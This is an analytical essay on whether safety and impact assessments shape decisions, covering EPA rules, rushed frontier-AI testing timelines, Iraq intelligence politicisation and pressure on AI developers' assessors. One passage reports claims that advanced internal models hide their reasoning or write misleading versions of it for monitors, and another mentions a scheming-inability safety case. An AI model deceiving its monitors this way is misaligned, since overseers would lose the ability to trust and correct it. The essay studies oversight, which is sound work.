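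This case comes unusually close to passing the counterfactual test. The administration had made its intentions known before it saw the results, then did the opposite. Christopher DeMuth, who oversaw the review of the rule at the White House budget office, said "a very fine piece of analysis" had persuaded everyone. He had some interest in praising a process he ran, but the change of direction is on the public record.

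In 1997, Richard Morgenstern published twelve case studies of EPA rules by economists who had worked on them. According to Hahn and Tetlock's summary, all of the economists thought the analysis had improved the rule. It had cut costs in all twelve cases and raised benefits in five. The economists were judging their own work, and the rules weren't chosen at random, so we can't conclude that analysis improves every EPA rule. But the specific savings they identified are stronger evidence than a general opinion that the work was useful.

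Williams also reprints a tally from a 1998 report by the General Accounting Office, which audits the government for Congress. Officials said that ten analyses had helped identify the most cost-effective approach, two had been used to defend or document a decision, and only one had played no role. Officials have a reason to say they used analyses that taxpayers paid for, so I expect the analyses influenced decisions somewhat less than officials reported.

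Even in the favourable cases, analysis mostly changed details. Some of Morgenstern's economists said that it had helped to set how strict a rule should be without changing how the agency saw the problem. Hahn and Tetlock describe the same pattern in the 1990 amendments to the Clean Air Act, which one of them helped to draft. Economic analysis helped to soften early proposals on toxic emissions that would have required unworkable or extremely expensive controls, but nobody was using it to decide whether to have a law. Such changes can still be worth billions of dollars.

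Politics often determines how much influence analysis can have. Stuart Shapiro, a former OIRA analyst who interviewed government analysts for a 2016 book, explains in the GW Regulatory Studies Center's *The Intersection of Politics and Analysis* that officials responding to a disaster may care more about looking responsive than about whether an expensive rule would have prevented it. Analysis also has less influence when groups that usually oppose each other agree. Consumer groups supported an FDA rule on the manufacture of dietary supplements to rein in rogue producers, and large companies supported it because it would keep out competitors. Economists estimated that the rule would cost over $100 million, but they had no powerful ally interested in that estimate.

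### The case for early, simple analysis

Christopher Carrigan and Shapiro argued in 2017 that agencies put too much effort into analysis and do it too late. A long, technical document that arrives after officials have picked an option is unlikely to change their minds, and its complexity makes it hard for anyone else to challenge. They proposed that agencies instead do rough calculations for several options before choosing one.

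A made-up example shows how a rough early analysis could be worth more than a flawless late one. An agency must choose between designs A and B, and the better design is worth $100 million more than the other. Staff think there is a 60% chance that A is better, so choosing A without analysis gains $60 million on average. A rough early analysis that identifies the better design three times in four would raise this to $75 million, so it is worth $15 million. A flawless analysis would be worth $40 million if the agency always followed it. But suppose it arrives after the agency has written its rule around A, and officials would switch in only a quarter of the cases where B is better. It is then worth $10 million, before subtracting the extra cost of doing it. The flawless analysis is worth more than the rough one only if officials would switch in more than three-eighths of the cases where B is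 better.

Early analysis also has problems. Rough calculations tend to leave out whatever is hard to measure, and an official who favours one option can choose convenient assumptions early as easily as late. Starting earlier does not help if Congress has already dictated the answer. The lead case suggests that a rough early analysis and a fuller study work well together, since EPA decided after a first look that the question deserved the fuller study, which then supported a stricter limit.

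### How far this applies to AI developers

None of these studies shows how often an impact analysis informs a decision. Harrington and Morgenstern, in *Evaluating Regulatory Impact Analyses*, found a fair number of evaluations of the documents themselves but far fewer of whether they led to better rules. Ellig's 22% measures what agencies claimed. An agency might report a use that never happened in order to please reviewers, or omit a real one because opponents can attack an analysis in court if the agency relied on it. Williams measured opinions, and Farrow measured one narrow kind of effect.

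Newer work has not filled the gap. Brookings' *Engaging Economics Researchers to Improve Regulatory Analysis* (2026) describes economic research as having an "essential and direct role" in regulatory analysis, but research can shape an analysis that has no effect on the decision. *Regulatory Impact Analysis and Litigation Risk* suggests that the weak influence found in older studies "may be changing". Policy may instead be reducing the influence of analysis. The Bloustein School at Rutgers University, where Shapiro is dean, summarises his argument that a Trump administration memo from OIRA directs agencies to ignore analysis in key situations and could end a decades-old norm.

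Agencies also work under checks that AI developers mostly lack. They publish a proposal and its analysis while they can still change the rule, whereas a system card normally comes out with the model. OIRA's reviewers work outside the agency, and Williams's economists thought that without these reviewers, their own analyses would have little chance of affecting policy unless a statute required it. This evidence suggests that, all else equal, a developer's assessment would have less influence than an agency's.

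Courts complicate the comparison between agencies and AI developers. The threat of a lawsuit gives an agency a reason to do careful work, but also a reason to write the document as a defence of its choice. A developer that faces less legal risk might write more frankly, or might write little.

Agencies and developers also have different incentives. An agency restricts other people's businesses, and its staff may exaggerate the benefits of doing so. A developer assesses a product it wants to sell, so it is tempted to play down the danger. But developers have the advantage of being able to reverse decisions quickly. An agency usually has to repeat the whole procedure to change a final rule, while a developer can tighten a model's safeguards or withdraw access within days of a bad result.

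## Release dates and the time left for testing AI models

A developer can withdraw a model within days of releasing it, but calling off a launch at the last minute can be expensive because the company may already have promised the model to customers, briefed journalists and reserved computing power. If training runs late and the launch date doesn't change, testers have less time. They may have to start on an unfinished version, and their results may arrive when executives have little opportunity to act on them. Sometimes the public report isn't ready until after the release.

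These problems make each other worse, as a small change to the earlier example shows. The hypothetical developer's test flags 16 of its 20 dangerous models and 98 safe ones, and releasing a flagged model loses about 19.5 on average. Suppose cancelling a launch late loses 10. The developer should still hold back every flagged model, because cancelling loses less than releasing.

Now suppose testers have so little time that they catch only 40% of the dangerous models. They flag 8 dangerous models and 98 safe ones, and releasing a flagged model loses only about 5.8 on average. Cancelling now loses more than releasing, so the developer does better to ignore the flag, and the test is worth nothing. Executives who ignore it are acting sensibly on the information they have, but they made a mistake earlier, when they set a schedule that weakened the test and made cancelling expensive.

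### GPT-4o and the fallback plan

OpenAI's release of GPT-4o in May 2024 is an unusually well-documented case of testing against a deadline. In July, The Washington Post reported that OpenAI's leaders had set the launch date and that some safety staff felt pressured to rush the tests. The release was the company's first big chance to apply its Preparedness Framework. OpenAI had invited employees to a launch party before testing began, and the evaluations took one week. One person familiar with the matter told the newspaper, "We basically failed at the process."

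OpenAI replied that it "didn't cut corners" and had initially held back some multimedia features to continue its safety work. A member of the preparedness team admitted the timing had been "squeezed" but said a week was enough to complete the tests. Staff had done practice runs in the weeks before and had human evaluators standing by in several cities.

The same team member said he and company leaders had agreed in April that if the evaluations found anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested. This plan would have let the company act on a bad result without delaying the launch. The party is therefore poor evidence that OpenAI had already decided to launch the final version, since there would have been a launch to celebrate whichever version it chose.

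But the account comes from one anonymous member of a team under criticism, and it includes no threshold for what would count as an alarming result. Staff had also warned the Safety Advisory Group that it would have little time to analyse the results, so the company might not have learned in time that it needed the fallback plan.

### From months to days

OpenAI promised to allow more time in future, but in April 2025 the Financial Times' *OpenAI slashes AI model safety testing time* (2025) reported that testers worried that the company was rushing out its technology. The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*, which summarizes the story, says GPT-4 was tested for six months, while testers had only days for the new reasoning model o3. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* adds that some testers had less than a week.

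Testers also objected to what OpenAI was testing. The company had committed to specialised tests for misuse, such as training a model further on biology to see whether it could help someone make a weapon, but had done this only with older, less capable models. It also tested "checkpoints", versions saved before training finished. OpenAI replied that the checkpoints were nearly identical to the final models and that automation had made testing more efficient. Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, said the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness.

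The time outside testers had to test models did not simply fall from months to days. In *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, the blogger miclchen used an AI model to collect the testing periods that outside testers had reported, and spot-checked the results. Companies often don't disclose these periods, so the examples here may not be typical. METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, spent about three weeks on o3 and the smaller o4-mini.

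| Model and release | Outside tester | Reported time |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, February 2025 | METR | 7 days, on an earlier checkpoint |
| o3 and o4-mini, April 2025 | METR | about 3 weeks |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | METR | 3 weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | UK AI Security Institute | 8 days |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | UK AI Security Institute | 3 working days |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days |

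The testing periods do not steadily shrink, but most are short. Under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most such evaluations. Of these models, only GPT-5 was available to testers for that long, as METR received access four weeks before its release. METR delivered its preliminary results on 1 August, so OpenAI would have had six days before the launch to respond to any serious finding.

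Lack of time affected what the assessment of Claude Opus 4.6 could conclude. Apollo Research received a first version of the model on 24 January, 12 days before Anthropic released it. Apollo decided not to give a formal assessment because it expected developing the necessary experiments to take a long time. Anthropic disclosed this in the system card and released the model on schedule. We can't tell what Apollo would have found, but when an outside tester doesn't reach a conclusion, its work gives executives no reason to stop a release.

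OpenAI reported in the system card that its Safety Advisory Group had reviewed the results and found both o3 and o4-mini below the High threshold in every category. This indicates that the company did carry out its internal review, but it doesn't resolve the testers' complaint about how little time they had to produce the results.

### Reports that come late or not at all

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 without a model card, Google's term for a system card. Nolan and Kahn (2025) reported in *Google’s latest AI model is missing a key safety report* that critics thought this broke promises the company had made to the White House and at an international summit in Seoul. Google told Nolan and Kahn that it had tested the model before release and that documents were "forthcoming". Its head of product for Gemini said on 3 April that the release was "experimental". But according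 to TIME, Google had just opened the model to all of its hundreds of millions of free users.

Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) came out on 16 April, 22 days after the model's release, and listed a report on dangerous capabilities as "coming soon". Google published details of its evaluations of these capabilities on 28 April. They showed significant but not yet dangerous improvements in areas such as hacking.

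*Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro* (Kahn and Nolan, 2025) reports two explanations that Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a think tank, suggested for the delay in publishing the test results. Google might not have finished its tests, or it might have finished them and withheld the results until a fuller release. In the second case, the results could have informed the decision to release the model even though the public saw them late. Google said it tested the model before release, which supports the second explanation, but it gave no dates.

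Google told TIME that it gave the model to the UK's AI Security Institute only after 25 March, so the institute's findings cannot have influenced the first release, though they could have affected later versions. In August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google of violating its safety pledges, and the company replied that it was fulfilling them.

Google DeepMind's safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro was far more detailed than the first model card, but its external reviewers couldn't tell whether it was used in the deployment decision or was only a research exercise. According to *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, DeepMind clarified the main claim before the review began and had a chance to comment on a draft near the end. The paper recommends that reviewers ask for an explicit account of the decisions a safety case is supposed to support.

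OpenAI, too, has released products without a safety report ready. It released its Deep Research tool in February 2025 and published the safety report 22 days later, though it said it had tested the tool rigorously. On 14 April it released GPT-4.1 without a system card. TechCrunch's *OpenAI ships GPT-4.1 without a safety report* (2025) quotes a spokesperson saying that GPT-4.1 was "not a frontier model" and so would not get one.

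OpenAI reasoned that its o-series models were stronger than GPT-4.1 on many benchmarks. This is sensible up to a point, because a weaker model would probably pass the safety tests that a stronger one passes. But GPT-4.1 beat some of OpenAI's existing models at programming, and a model that is weaker overall can still be stronger in one dangerous area. OpenAI may have checked for this before the launch. TechCrunch's *OpenAI brings its GPT-4.1 models to ChatGPT* reported that when OpenAI later added GPT-4.1 to ChatGPT, it also opened a website for publishing internal safety results more often.

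### The Deep Think dispute

On 12 February 2026, Google upgraded Deep Think, a mode in which Gemini reasons for longer about hard problems. The new version scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro, according to The Decoder's *Google Deepmind upgrades Gemini 3 Deep Think*. In its safety framework, Google promises new evaluations when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance".

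The Midas Project, a group that tracks AI companies' safety promises, asked Google whether it had published any safety evaluations for the upgraded Deep Think. According to Gallagher in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, a spokesperson first replied that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro, so the existing evaluations applied. When the group asked again, the spokesperson added that Google had done "additional safety evaluations" and found the model safe to launch. A week after the upgrade, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card. Gallagher infers that Deep Think had been running on this new model all along. *Google launches Gemini 3.1 Pro AI model across major platforms* (Swagath, 2026) also links the two, describing the upgraded Deep Think as the new model's technical foundation.

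The jump in the benchmark score is weaker evidence than it looks, because it compares a mode that reasons for longer with a model that doesn't use that mode, and some of the gain may come from the extra reasoning. But Google had treated an earlier version of Deep Think as a reason for new tests. The Decoder reported that in August 2025 Google gave Gemini 2.5 Deep Think a full safety review because of "exceptional differences" from earlier models.

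Google's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) reports that a full evaluation focused on Deep Think, the upgraded mode, found the model below every critical capability level. The card does not date the tests. If staff finished them before 12 February, Google kept its promise to test, and its first reply was misleading. If they finished them the following week, Google launched Deep Think without the full evaluation, and the results came too late to inform that decision.

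### Is a short final phase enough?

Developers argue that the last few days of testing are only the end of a much longer process. They run automated tests and assess earlier versions of their models throughout development. This could well be better than one long examination at the end because, as with the lead rule at EPA, early results arrive while people can still change their plans.

Automation speeds up existing tests, but people still need time to work out what a model can do with the right help. TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test* reported that METR tested o3 only with simple software for running it as an agent, and expected more effort to produce better scores. Hurried tests like these tend to make a model look less capable than it is, so executives should give a reassuring result from a one-week test less weight than an alarming one.

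Automated tests may also be getting harder to trust. In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) cites sources who say that the most advanced internal models sometimes hide their reasoning or write misleading versions of it for monitors. At OpenAI, a high automated score can trigger slower work by experts, which is hard to fit into a launch week.

Testing an earlier version of a model is enough if the model changes little afterwards. OpenAI could show this by running the same tests on the checkpoint and the final model and publishing both sets of scores. If automation has made testing as quick as the company says, this would take very little extra time.

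Google's case for continuous assessment depends on a "safety buffer". It sets an alert threshold below each critical capability level and assumes that if a model stays under the alert threshold, no model it builds before the next scheduled tests will reach the critical level. It also tests after any significant jump in capability. In cybersecurity, Gemini 3 Pro had already crossed the alert threshold, so Google could not rely on the buffer to justify skipping new cyber tests for Deep Think. Google had a stronger basis for relying on the buffer in other areas. In machine learning research, for example, the average score rose from 1.04 to 1.27 times the human baseline but stayed below the alert threshold.

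The most direct way to settle whether a short final testing phase is enough would be to give outside testers several months with models that developers have already released, including versions without safeguards. If it is enough, the testers should rarely find a dangerous capability that the developer missed. Being sure would require testing a fair number of models, since a few clean results would prove little, as would a few releases.

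Such retests would show whether the original assessments were accurate, but not whether they arrived in time to affect the release decision. To judge that, outsiders would need to know when the company set the launch date, how often it moved the date, when the final version was ready, when executives received the results, and how late they could still have cancelled without great expense. OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's release and told Mills that new safety requirements could slow future releases. Anthropic told her that it may hold back "even when it costs us".

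## Pressure on the people who write the assessment

Even with enough time, an assessor may find it hard to report a result that their boss does not want. Researchers have studied this problem longest in government intelligence, where analysts describe foreign threats to the politicians who decide how to respond. Like a developer's safety staff, these analysts work for the people whose plans their findings could disrupt, and they usually have to judge something uncertain.

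### How a leader's wishes reach analysts

The political scientist Joshua Rovner defines politicisation as "the manipulation of intelligence to reflect policy preferences" in SMU's *Joshua Rovner on Iraq and the Politics of Intelligence*. Ordinary contact between analysts and policymakers does not count. Rovner argues that politicisation makes analysts sound more confident than their evidence allows, because an estimate full of doubts doesn't help a leader win an argument. His book *Fixing the Facts* (2011) treats neglect, where leaders ignore the analysis, as a separate failure.

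The crudest form of pressure is a direct order. In *The Perils of Politicization*, Paul Pillar, who spent 28 years at the CIA, gives an example from the early 1960s. The agency's director, John McCone, sent back a pessimistic draft about the war in Vietnam and told the analysts to heed officials who were more optimistic. They revised it, but within months events had proved the first draft right, and McCone apologised. Pillar thinks such orders are rare and often fail, because everyone can see they are improper.

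Repeated questioning is harder to classify, because a policymaker who keeps challenging a conclusion may expose a mistake in it or may wear the analysts down. Selective requests are even subtler. If leaders repeatedly ask for evidence of one threat, every report they get may be accurate, but the growing number of reports makes the threat look serious. Pillar notes that leaders can fool themselves this way, because they forget that their own interest led to so many reports.

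Analysts can also censor themselves without being told to. They know from public speeches which findings would be welcome. In August 1964, analysts at the National Security Agency had to decide from unclear intercepts whether North Vietnamese boats had attacked American destroyers for a second time in three days. The Johnson administration wanted to announce an attack. The analysts said there had been one, and they were probably wrong. An agency historian later called the question an "analytic coin toss". Pillar argues that when the evidence is that evenly balanced, merely knowing what the boss would prefer can decide the conclusion.

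When leaders ignore an assessment, its analysis stays intact but is useless. Leaders who don't care what analysts think may still pressure them for a favourable document to show to other people.

### The decision on Iraq and the October 2002 estimate

By 2002, the Bush administration believed that Iraq was a major threat it had to address, according to *Commission on the Intelligence Capabilities of the United States* (Colby and Baker, 2014). That July, after talks in Washington, the head of Britain's foreign intelligence service reported that the administration was planning for war and that "the intelligence and facts were being fixed around that policy". *Analysts and Policymakers* (Wald, 2006) points out that the intelligence chief did not specify who had told him what.

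In September 2002, Congress asked the American intelligence agencies for a joint assessment of Iraq's weapons, called a National Intelligence Estimate. The White House never requested one. The Arms Control Association's *Iraq Intelligence Failures* notes that before the estimate was complete, Vice President Cheney had already stated that Iraq possessed chemical and biological weapons and was developing nuclear ones. The agencies finished the estimate in three weeks, and it supported all of those claims. After the invasion of March 2003, investigators found that the claims were wrong.

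Pillar had coordinated the intelligence agencies' work on Iraq. In a 2006 Foreign Affairs article, quoted by IPS News, he wrote that the White House had turned to intelligence "to justify a decision already made" rather than to help it decide, which is an example of ratifying use. His main evidence is that no policymaker in the administration asked him for any assessment of Iraq until a year into the war, a point the Carnegie Endowment's *Pillar of Truth* (2006) singles out.

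FPRI (2006), a foreign policy think tank, published a scornful reply that portrayed Pillar as a low-level official aggrieved that nobody had consulted him. A better objection is that the president received intelligence briefings every day without asking for them, and these could have hardened his views. According to Wald's essay, the daily briefings on Iraqi weapons were "disturbingly one-sided". Still, by Pillar's account nobody asked what was likely to happen after an invasion, which a government seriously weighing one would presumably have wanted to know.

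The estimate may have mattered more in Congress. Senator John Rockefeller, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, said in 2004 that Congress would not have authorised the war had it known the truth. Pillar is less sure, because he thinks members who supported the war wanted the estimate as a public reason for their votes. But a document that ratifies a decision for the people who commissioned a policy can also inform others who have to approve it. A system card could likewise inform customers who are still undecided, even if the developer's executives have already made up their minds.

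The sequence in Britain is clearer because an official inquiry set it out. Lord Butler said in a statement, printed in the Acronym Institute's *'Collective' Misjudgements, the Butler Report finds 'Serious Flaws'* (2004), that the government decided in early 2002 to take stronger action against Iraq, though not necessarily military action. No new intelligence had prompted the change. In March, officials recognised that their intelligence was too weak to convince the United Nations that Iraq was breaching its obligations. More intelligence arrived over the summer, and in September the government published a dossier that it could use to argue for the new policy.

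### What the inquiries found

No major inquiry concluded that politicians had forced analysts to change their judgements. The Senate committee's staff interviewed over 200 people and read more than 45,000 documents. They found no evidence that political pressure had caused the exaggerations in the estimate, according to the press release in the Acronym Institute's *Senate Intelligence Committee Report on Pre-War Intelligence on Iraq* (2004). The Democrats approved the report but disputed this conclusion. The Los Angeles Times' *Question of Pressure Splits Panel* describes how they pointed to an August 2002 meeting at which Pentagon policy staff criticised the CIA for failing to link Iraq to al-Qaida.

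The WMD Commission, a bipartisan panel that Bush appointed in 2004, led by Laurence Silberman and Charles Robb, looked more closely at how the analysts had worked. It concluded that they had not changed any judgement under political pressure, and it defended policymakers who ask hard questions, even when they do so because they dislike the answer. But it described a climate in which analysts felt that doubts about Iraq's weapons would be unwelcome.

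One episode shows how difficult this climate is to interpret. The estimate relied heavily on aluminium tubes that Iraq was buying, supposedly to enrich uranium. Experts at the Department of Energy thought the tubes were more likely for rockets and said so in the estimate, but the department still endorsed the broader conclusion that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme. One participant told the commission that the department had not wanted to "come out before the war" and deny it. That sounds like self-censorship, but the department also gave weight to reports that Iraq was seeking uranium in Niger, which gave it a reason of its own, though a poor one, to endorse the conclusion. The State Department's analysts, who worked for the same administration, dissented outright.

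Pillar complained that these inquiries asked too simple a question. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Intelligence, Policy, and the War in Iraq* records him saying at a 2006 meeting that investigators had in effect asked analysts whether anyone had twisted their arms, and that the analysts had naturally said no. He thought the influence lay in details, such as managers letting welcome drafts through review more easily than unwelcome ones. But when the chairman asked how the picture would have differed without any politicisation, Pillar expected differences in caveats and emphasis and doubted that the main judgements on weapons would have changed much.

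The Carnegie Endowment (2005) criticized the commission more specifically for not addressing allegations of pressure in its conclusions. Some intelligence officers had told reporters before the war that superiors were pushing them to support the administration's claims, and one analyst had sued, alleging that the CIA removed him for refusing to falsify his reporting. Carnegie acknowledged that these allegations might be untrue. The commission's mandate also did not let it examine how policymakers used the intelligence they received, so its verdict has little bearing on Pillar's claim that policymakers had already decided.

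In Britain, Butler also found no deliberate distortion, and the Chilcot inquiry, which reported in 2016, found no evidence that the prime minister's office had improperly influenced the dossier's text, according to The Conversation. Lord Hutton, a judge who had looked at the matter earlier, was less certain. The British Academy recounts that he thought the chairman of the Joint Intelligence Committee, which took responsibility for the dossier, might have been "subconsciously influenced" by the prime minister's press staff, who had suggested wording.

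All the same, the dossier misled its readers. Butler found that it left out the committee's warnings about how thin the intelligence was, and thought that writing a document for the government to use in advocacy had strained the committee's neutrality. Chilcot, quoted in Business Insider's *CHILCOT*, said that the government had presented its judgements with unjustified certainty and that the committee should have told the prime minister, Tony Blair, as much. Wald reports that the original American estimate contained forty caveats and that the public version dropped fifteen of them. In both countries, the distortion that is easiest to document arose between the secret assessment and the published one. Anyone who obtained a developer's internal risk assessment could usefully compare its caveats with those in the system card.

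### Did the pressure change the analysis?

Intelligence on Iraq offers a rough test of how pressure affects assessments, because analysts faced different amounts of it on different subjects. They reported the most pressure over Iraq's links to al-Qaida. Superiors repeatedly had them search old reports for connections they might have missed. The analysts held to their view that there had been some contacts but no formal relationship, and the Senate committee judged that view reasonable. They described less interference in their assessments of Iraq's weapons, which were almost entirely wrong.

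Pressure alone therefore cannot explain the errors. More likely, analysts had no reason to resist because they already believed Saddam Hussein was hiding weapons, as he had in the past. Wald says they had in effect reversed the burden of proof, demanding evidence that the weapons did not exist. On al-Qaida, their settled view contradicted what their superiors wanted, and they defended it.

The al-Qaida questions still did some damage. The administration used selected scraps of raw intelligence to give the public the impression of an alliance anyway. In a passage that the Sun Journal quotes, Pillar wondered how much other counterterrorism work had gone undone in the meantime. He also believes that these fights made the agencies less willing to have another one over weapons. If he is right, pressure on one subject distorted the analysis of another, and an inquiry that asked analysts about each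 subject separately would not detect it.

In an April 2004 staff survey, 17% of analysts at the CIA's weapons centre said that some managers with strong views made it difficult to publish opposing ones, compared with 23% across the agency's analysis division. The centre was responsible for many of the worst errors on Iraq, but its analysts were no more likely to report this problem than those in the division as a whole.

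The survey may have missed the people with the most to complain about. In late 2003, one of the centre's analysts correctly argued that "Curveball", the main source for claims about mobile biological weapons laboratories, had invented his story. His office director accused him of "making waves", and managers later asked him to leave the centre. A colleague who wanted to correct the record on chemical weapons said that he was also made to leave. These events came a year after the 2002 estimate and could not have distorted it, but they delayed the corrections and showed everyone else that they might be made to leave if they dissented.

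Changes in assessments over time can also suggest pressure. The Carnegie Endowment's *Intelligence Failures* (2004) compared the October 2002 estimate with earlier assessments and concluded that the shift "suggests, but does not prove" undue influence from policymakers. But new information can also change an assessment, and by 2002 the agencies had received over 100 reports from Curveball, although these were false.

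The best evidence of distortion is a draft that predates the pressure. In McCone's case, analysts had written down their conclusion before he objected, and they then changed it although the evidence had not changed. Similarly, Williams had calculated the costs of the FDA's seafood rule before his managers pressed him for lower estimates. Without an early draft, an investigator has to guess what the analysts would otherwise have written.

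### An estimate that constrained a president

In December 2007, the US government published the main conclusions of an intelligence estimate on Iran. The intelligence agencies judged with high confidence that Iran had halted its nuclear weapons programme in 2003. This was awkward for President Bush, who less than two months earlier had linked an Iranian bomb to the danger of a third world war. In his memoir, *Decision Points* (2010), he wrote that the estimate had tied his hands on military action, because he could not have explained attacking the nuclear facilities of a country that his own agencies said had no active weapons programme.

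By Bush's account, a different finding would have left him freer to attack, though he might well have decided against it anyway with two wars already under way. The estimate seems to have constrained him mainly because the public could read it. Leaders like to cite intelligence because people trust it, and that trust also makes it hard for them to act against a published estimate.

Bush also wondered whether the agencies had underestimated Iran because they were anxious not to repeat their mistake on Iraq. A recent embarrassment can push analysts away from the conclusions their leaders want without necessarily making their assessments more accurate.

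The Iran estimate is probably an exception. Stephen Marrin, who studies intelligence, argues that strategic analysis usually has limited influence on American foreign policy, largely because policymakers assess the situation for themselves. Pillar similarly expects leaders with strong preferences to stick to their plans whatever analysts tell them. If so, even fully independent analysts will often have little effect.

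### Anthropic and the cost of a finding

In February 2026, Anthropic replaced its safety framework with a new version. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Holden Karnofsky, who led the drafting, describes "an enormous amount of pressure" under the old version to declare that the company's models lacked certain dangerous capabilities and that its safeguards were on track.

The pressure Karnofsky describes came from the consequences of a finding, and he mentions no order from above. Anthropic's old framework had thresholds for severe chemical and biological risks and for AI that could automate AI research. People generally understood it to require, beyond those thresholds, security strong enough to keep state-backed attackers from stealing the model. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to build that in the time available. Declaring that a model had crossed a threshold would therefore have forced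 Anthropic to pause or slow its work, perhaps for years, while its competitors carried on. He thought this would badly damage the company and do the public little good.

Karnofsky does not think Anthropic made any unreasonable calls. He has some credibility, since admitting to the pressure does not flatter the company. But he was also defending a new policy that relaxed the old commitments, and the new policy looks better if the old one's side effects sound worse. People under pressure are also not the best judges of whether it has affected them, and the CIA's analysts also sincerely denied that it had affected their work.

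Decisions can also be heavily biased even when each one is reasonable. Suppose a company faces ten decisions so close that an unbiased team would be equally likely to go either way, and so would decide about five in the company's favour. If pressure raises the chance of a favourable decision to 80%, the expected number rises to eight, and each of the eight looks defensible on its own. Even someone who could examine all ten would have trouble proving bias, because an unbiased team would reach eight or more favourable decisions about 5% of the time by chance.

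Karnofsky's description suggests that such close calls are common. He writes of a wide "grey zone" in which a company can show neither that a risk is low nor that it is high. In May 2025, Anthropic could no longer make a good enough case that its models added little to the risk of chemical and biological weapons, so it activated stronger protections. More than nine months later, after work that included a well-funded randomised trial, it still lacked compelling evidence that the risk was high.

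That decision counts against the suspicion that Anthropic settled every doubtful case in its own favour. It was also much less disruptive than a pause, since the company could put the protections in place and keep working. Perhaps assessors can resist pressure when a bad finding would require months of extra engineering, but find it much harder when it would require stopping work. Two episodes at one company are not enough to establish this.

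The new framework drops the implied promise to pause, and Karnofsky expects it to be easier to be honest when a conclusion no longer triggers such drastic consequences. He is probably right that staff can report a finding more safely when it commits nobody to anything, but executives can also safely ignore such a finding.

Publishing can also create pressure towards caution. After Anthropic wrote a public report on the protections it activated in 2025, staff considering changes to those protections often pointed out that the company would have to explain the changes in its next update. Karnofsky welcomes this because it discourages riskier choices without forbidding them. By his account, Anthropic's assessors felt pressure in both directions, but nothing he describes shows that it changed a conclusion.

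### OpenAI's reorganisation and dismissals

The dispute over whether OpenAI disbanded its preparedness team is partly about wording, since neither side contests who now does the work. TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) reports, citing the Financial Times, that OpenAI had divided the work among senior staff in existing teams, with separate people in charge of biological and cyber risks. Nobody appears to have lost a job. An OpenAI spokesperson told TNW on 18 August that the company had "not disbanded the Preparedness team" and that its research leaders in these areas all reported to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. The previous head of preparedness, Dylan Scandinaro, moved to studying self-improving AI about five months after joining from Anthropic.

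Critics can point out that OpenAI had already dissolved two other safety teams and had a motive to look lean before an expected stock market flotation. TNW also gives the case for the change, which is that warnings can pile up unread in a central risk office and specialists who sit with the engineers may notice problems sooner. Pillar describes the same trade-off in intelligence. Analysts who work close to policymakers are more relevant but less objective, and governments have mostly chosen to keep them close.

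The reorganisation is therefore not evidence that anyone pressured assessors, though it may have made pressure easier to apply. The first important result afterwards went against the company's commercial interests. In early August, about a week after the reported change, OpenAI's staff concluded that they could not rule out the Critical level for Astra, and the company restricted work on it. OpenAI has not said who made that decision, so it is hard to tell whether the new structure helped or whether people from the old team were still doing their old jobs.

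The October dismissals are more troubling. OpenAI announced on 9 October that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". The company said an investigation had found that they broke its rules on handling sensitive information, according to the Associated Press article *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). The three dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests ahead of safety. Korbak said he was told that the problem was how he had communicated with METR, the outside evaluator, and replied that talking to METR was his job. OpenAI says the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

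Outsiders can't tell which side is right without seeing what the researchers shared and what the rules allowed. A company has legitimate secrets, and a safety researcher can mishandle them. But colleagues may become more cautious either way. The three researchers wrote that they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had already discouraged open disagreement. An employee who is unsure what is allowed might tell an outside evaluator less, or soften an awkward paragraph, without being asked. This is only a prediction so far, since nobody has identified an OpenAI assessment that changed because of the dismissals. The dismissals also came five weeks after Astra's release, so they couldn't have affected the decision to release it.

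Employees at both companies have since raised a different worry, about what executives would do with a warning once they had it. In November, more than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates spoke to Mills. Researchers and staff with direct knowledge of the risks told her they feared that executives would choose profits over safety, and several thought their leaders had lost touch with how serious the dangers were. They were describing something closer to neglect of warnings than to pressure on the people who write them.

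## Evidence gathered and read to support a conclusion

An assessor under no pressure can still produce one-sided evidence. Safety staff at a frontier developer mostly want the company's model to be safe, and they are likely to feel relieved when a test suggests that it is. Psychologists call the effect of such wishes on people's conclusions motivated reasoning. It doesn't require dishonesty, so asking staff whether they were honest won't reveal it.

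### How wishes affect judgement

Kunda (1990) argued that people who want an accurate answer choose the methods they consider most appropriate, while people who want a particular answer choose the methods they consider most likely to produce it. People in the second group still can't believe just anything, because they also want to see themselves as objective and so need respectable reasons.

In *Motivated Reasoning and Performance on the Wason Selection Task*, Dawson, Gilovich and Regan describe two standards of proof. People in effect ask whether they can believe a claim they like, but whether they must believe one they dislike. They can usually accept the first because there is some evidence for almost any claim, and reject the second because almost every study has a flaw.

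In 1992, the psychologists Peter Ditto and David Lopez demonstrated the difference with a strip of ordinary paper. Their colleague Daniel Gilbert described the experiment in a newspaper article quoted in Decision Science News' *Use of Differential Decision Criteria for Preferred and Nonpreferred Conclusions*. Participants put saliva on the strip and waited to see whether it turned green, believing this was a test for a dangerous enzyme deficiency. Some were told that green meant they had the deficiency, and others that it meant they were healthy. The strip never changed colour, and people hoping for green waited much longer before accepting the result.

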